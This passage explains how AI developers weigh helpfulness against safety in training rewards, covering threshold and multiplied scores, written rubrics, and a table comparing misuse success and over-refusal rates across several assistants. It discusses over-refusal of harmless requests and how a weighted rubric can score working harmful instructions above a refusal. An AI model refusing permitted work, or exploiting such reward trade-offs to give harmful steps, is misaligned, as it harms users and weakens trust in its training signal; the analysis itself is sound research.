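When only safety counts, the overview scores no higher than the bare refusal, which could encourage over-refusal. When only helpfulness counts, the working instructions score highest. A system that switches by prompt therefore depends heavily on sorting the prompts correctly, and a question about car thieves could reasonably go in either group. Llama 2's threshold gives some protection when a risky prompt has no tag. But if the safety model gave the instructions 0.3 instead of 0, they would pass the threshold and receive their full helpfulness score of 0.9. OpenAI's method of multiplying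 the two scores would give them only 0.27, so the overview would still score higher.

These differences are between the formulas and were not measured in the assistants. A real safety model may have learned to score informative answers above bare refusals, since Meta's guidelines asked annotators to prefer them. Supervised training also affects the assistants' answers.

Anthropic seems to have combined helpfulness and harm avoidance when choosing which responses to prefer. Yuan and colleagues cite its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, as describing a preference for responses that both comply with policy and are more helpful. They note that this balances the two goals implicitly, without a formula that weighs one score against the other.

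### Written rubrics

Some developers now replace a general helpfulness score with a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular prompt. A language model checks each answer against the list, and the results become the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, traces the practice to late 2024 and 2025, when developers wanted to extend reinforcement learning from mathematics and code to questions without a checkable answer. Language models often write the rubrics too. One set of instructions for science questions sets the number of criteria at 7 to 20, depending on the question's complexity. OpenAI had used a similar method for GPT-4, Rule-Based Rewards, which broke its safety policy into clauses and scored answers against them.

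*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends that a rubric cover safety along with accuracy, completeness and style, and that it include "pitfalls", which count against an answer. Each criterion has a weight. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, a language model scores each criterion from 0 to 4. With $s_i$ for the score on criterion $i$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ for its weight, the rubric reward is

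$$R_{\text{rubric}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This reward makes up half of the total. Citations and formatting contribute a fifth each, and the use of search tools a tenth.

A rubric therefore contains many separate judgements, but this formula combines them in a weighted sum, which has the usual weakness that enough help can outweigh harm. Suppose a rubric for the question about car thieves gives 5 points for answering it fully, 3 for accuracy and 2 for advice on protecting a car, and subtracts 7 for steps that someone could follow. Accurate working instructions without the advice score 1 point, and a refusal that gives only the advice scores 2. If the penalty were 5, the instructions would score 3, more than the refusal. Whoever writes the rubric sets the trade-off, and the writer may be a language model that sets a different one for every prompt.

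Developers can make individual criteria stricter. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a system for research reports that gives criteria positive or negative weights and follows the rule "no reward unless fully satisfied". Its developers trained a dedicated judge because checking every criterion with a large model would take dozens of calls per report. They found that the rubric's quality often mattered more than the judge's strength.

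When Meta filtered code examples for Llama 3, it kept only the answers that an earlier version of the model had passed for both correctness and style. Benchmark results initially got worse because the filter removed too many of the hard problems, and Meta recovered by revising some of the answers until they passed. A filter that required clear success on both helpfulness and harmlessness could similarly remove the ambiguous prompts that a policy could learn the most from.

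A written criterion is easier to inspect than a learned score, but a language model still has to decide whether an answer meets it. *Autorubric* (2026) calls rubric rewards interpretable but not deterministically verifiable. In its small experiment on following instructions, the average rubric score on training prompts rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over three passes through the data and then declined. On 81 held-out prompts it rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but the researchers had used the same prompts to choose which version of the model to keep. The same judge supplied both the training reward and the test scores, which makes the gain weaker evidence of real improvement.

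None of these results concerns harm. *RUBAS* (2026) applies rubrics to the safety of agents (models that act through software tools) and describes this use as underexplored. Its rubrics assess the whole sequence of an agent's actions, because an agent can do harm along the way and still end with an innocuous message.

### Refusal rates across developers

Developers also publish results for each other's assistants, and these results at least come from one set of tests. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) compares Muse Spark with three competitors. The first column below gives the percentage of attempts to get help with cyber misuse that succeeded. The other columns give the percentage of harmless requests refused in cybersecurity tasks, the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench, and agentic tasks.

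| Model | Misuse attempts that succeeded | Cybersecurity refusals | OR-Bench refusals | Agent task refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 9.0 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0 | 4.7 | 8.3 | 16.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 20.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.8 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 6.9 |

In cybersecurity, Muse Spark blocked the most misuse and refused the most harmless requests, as a simple trade-off would predict. But Gemini did better than GPT-5.4 on both measures, and it blocked almost as much misuse as Claude while refusing less than a quarter as many harmless requests. So these models do not all lie on one Pareto front. Over-refusal also varies by task. Claude refused the fewest harmless requests on OR-Bench and the most on agent tasks.

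High refusal rates on dangerous topics are harder to interpret. On virology questions that biosecurity specialists had marked for refusal, Meta's assistant refused 86.7%, Claude 47.6%, GPT-5.4 8.6% and Gemini 2.2%. These gaps probably reflect different policies on dual-use science as well as different training. An assistant trained to give safe partial answers can also score lower, because a high-level reply that leaves out the dangerous details may not count as a refusal. Meta ran this test on its deployed system, including additional safeguards, but measured Muse Spark's false refusals on the model alone, so the two figures can't be combined to show how much over-refusal Meta accepted in exchange for its high refusal rate.
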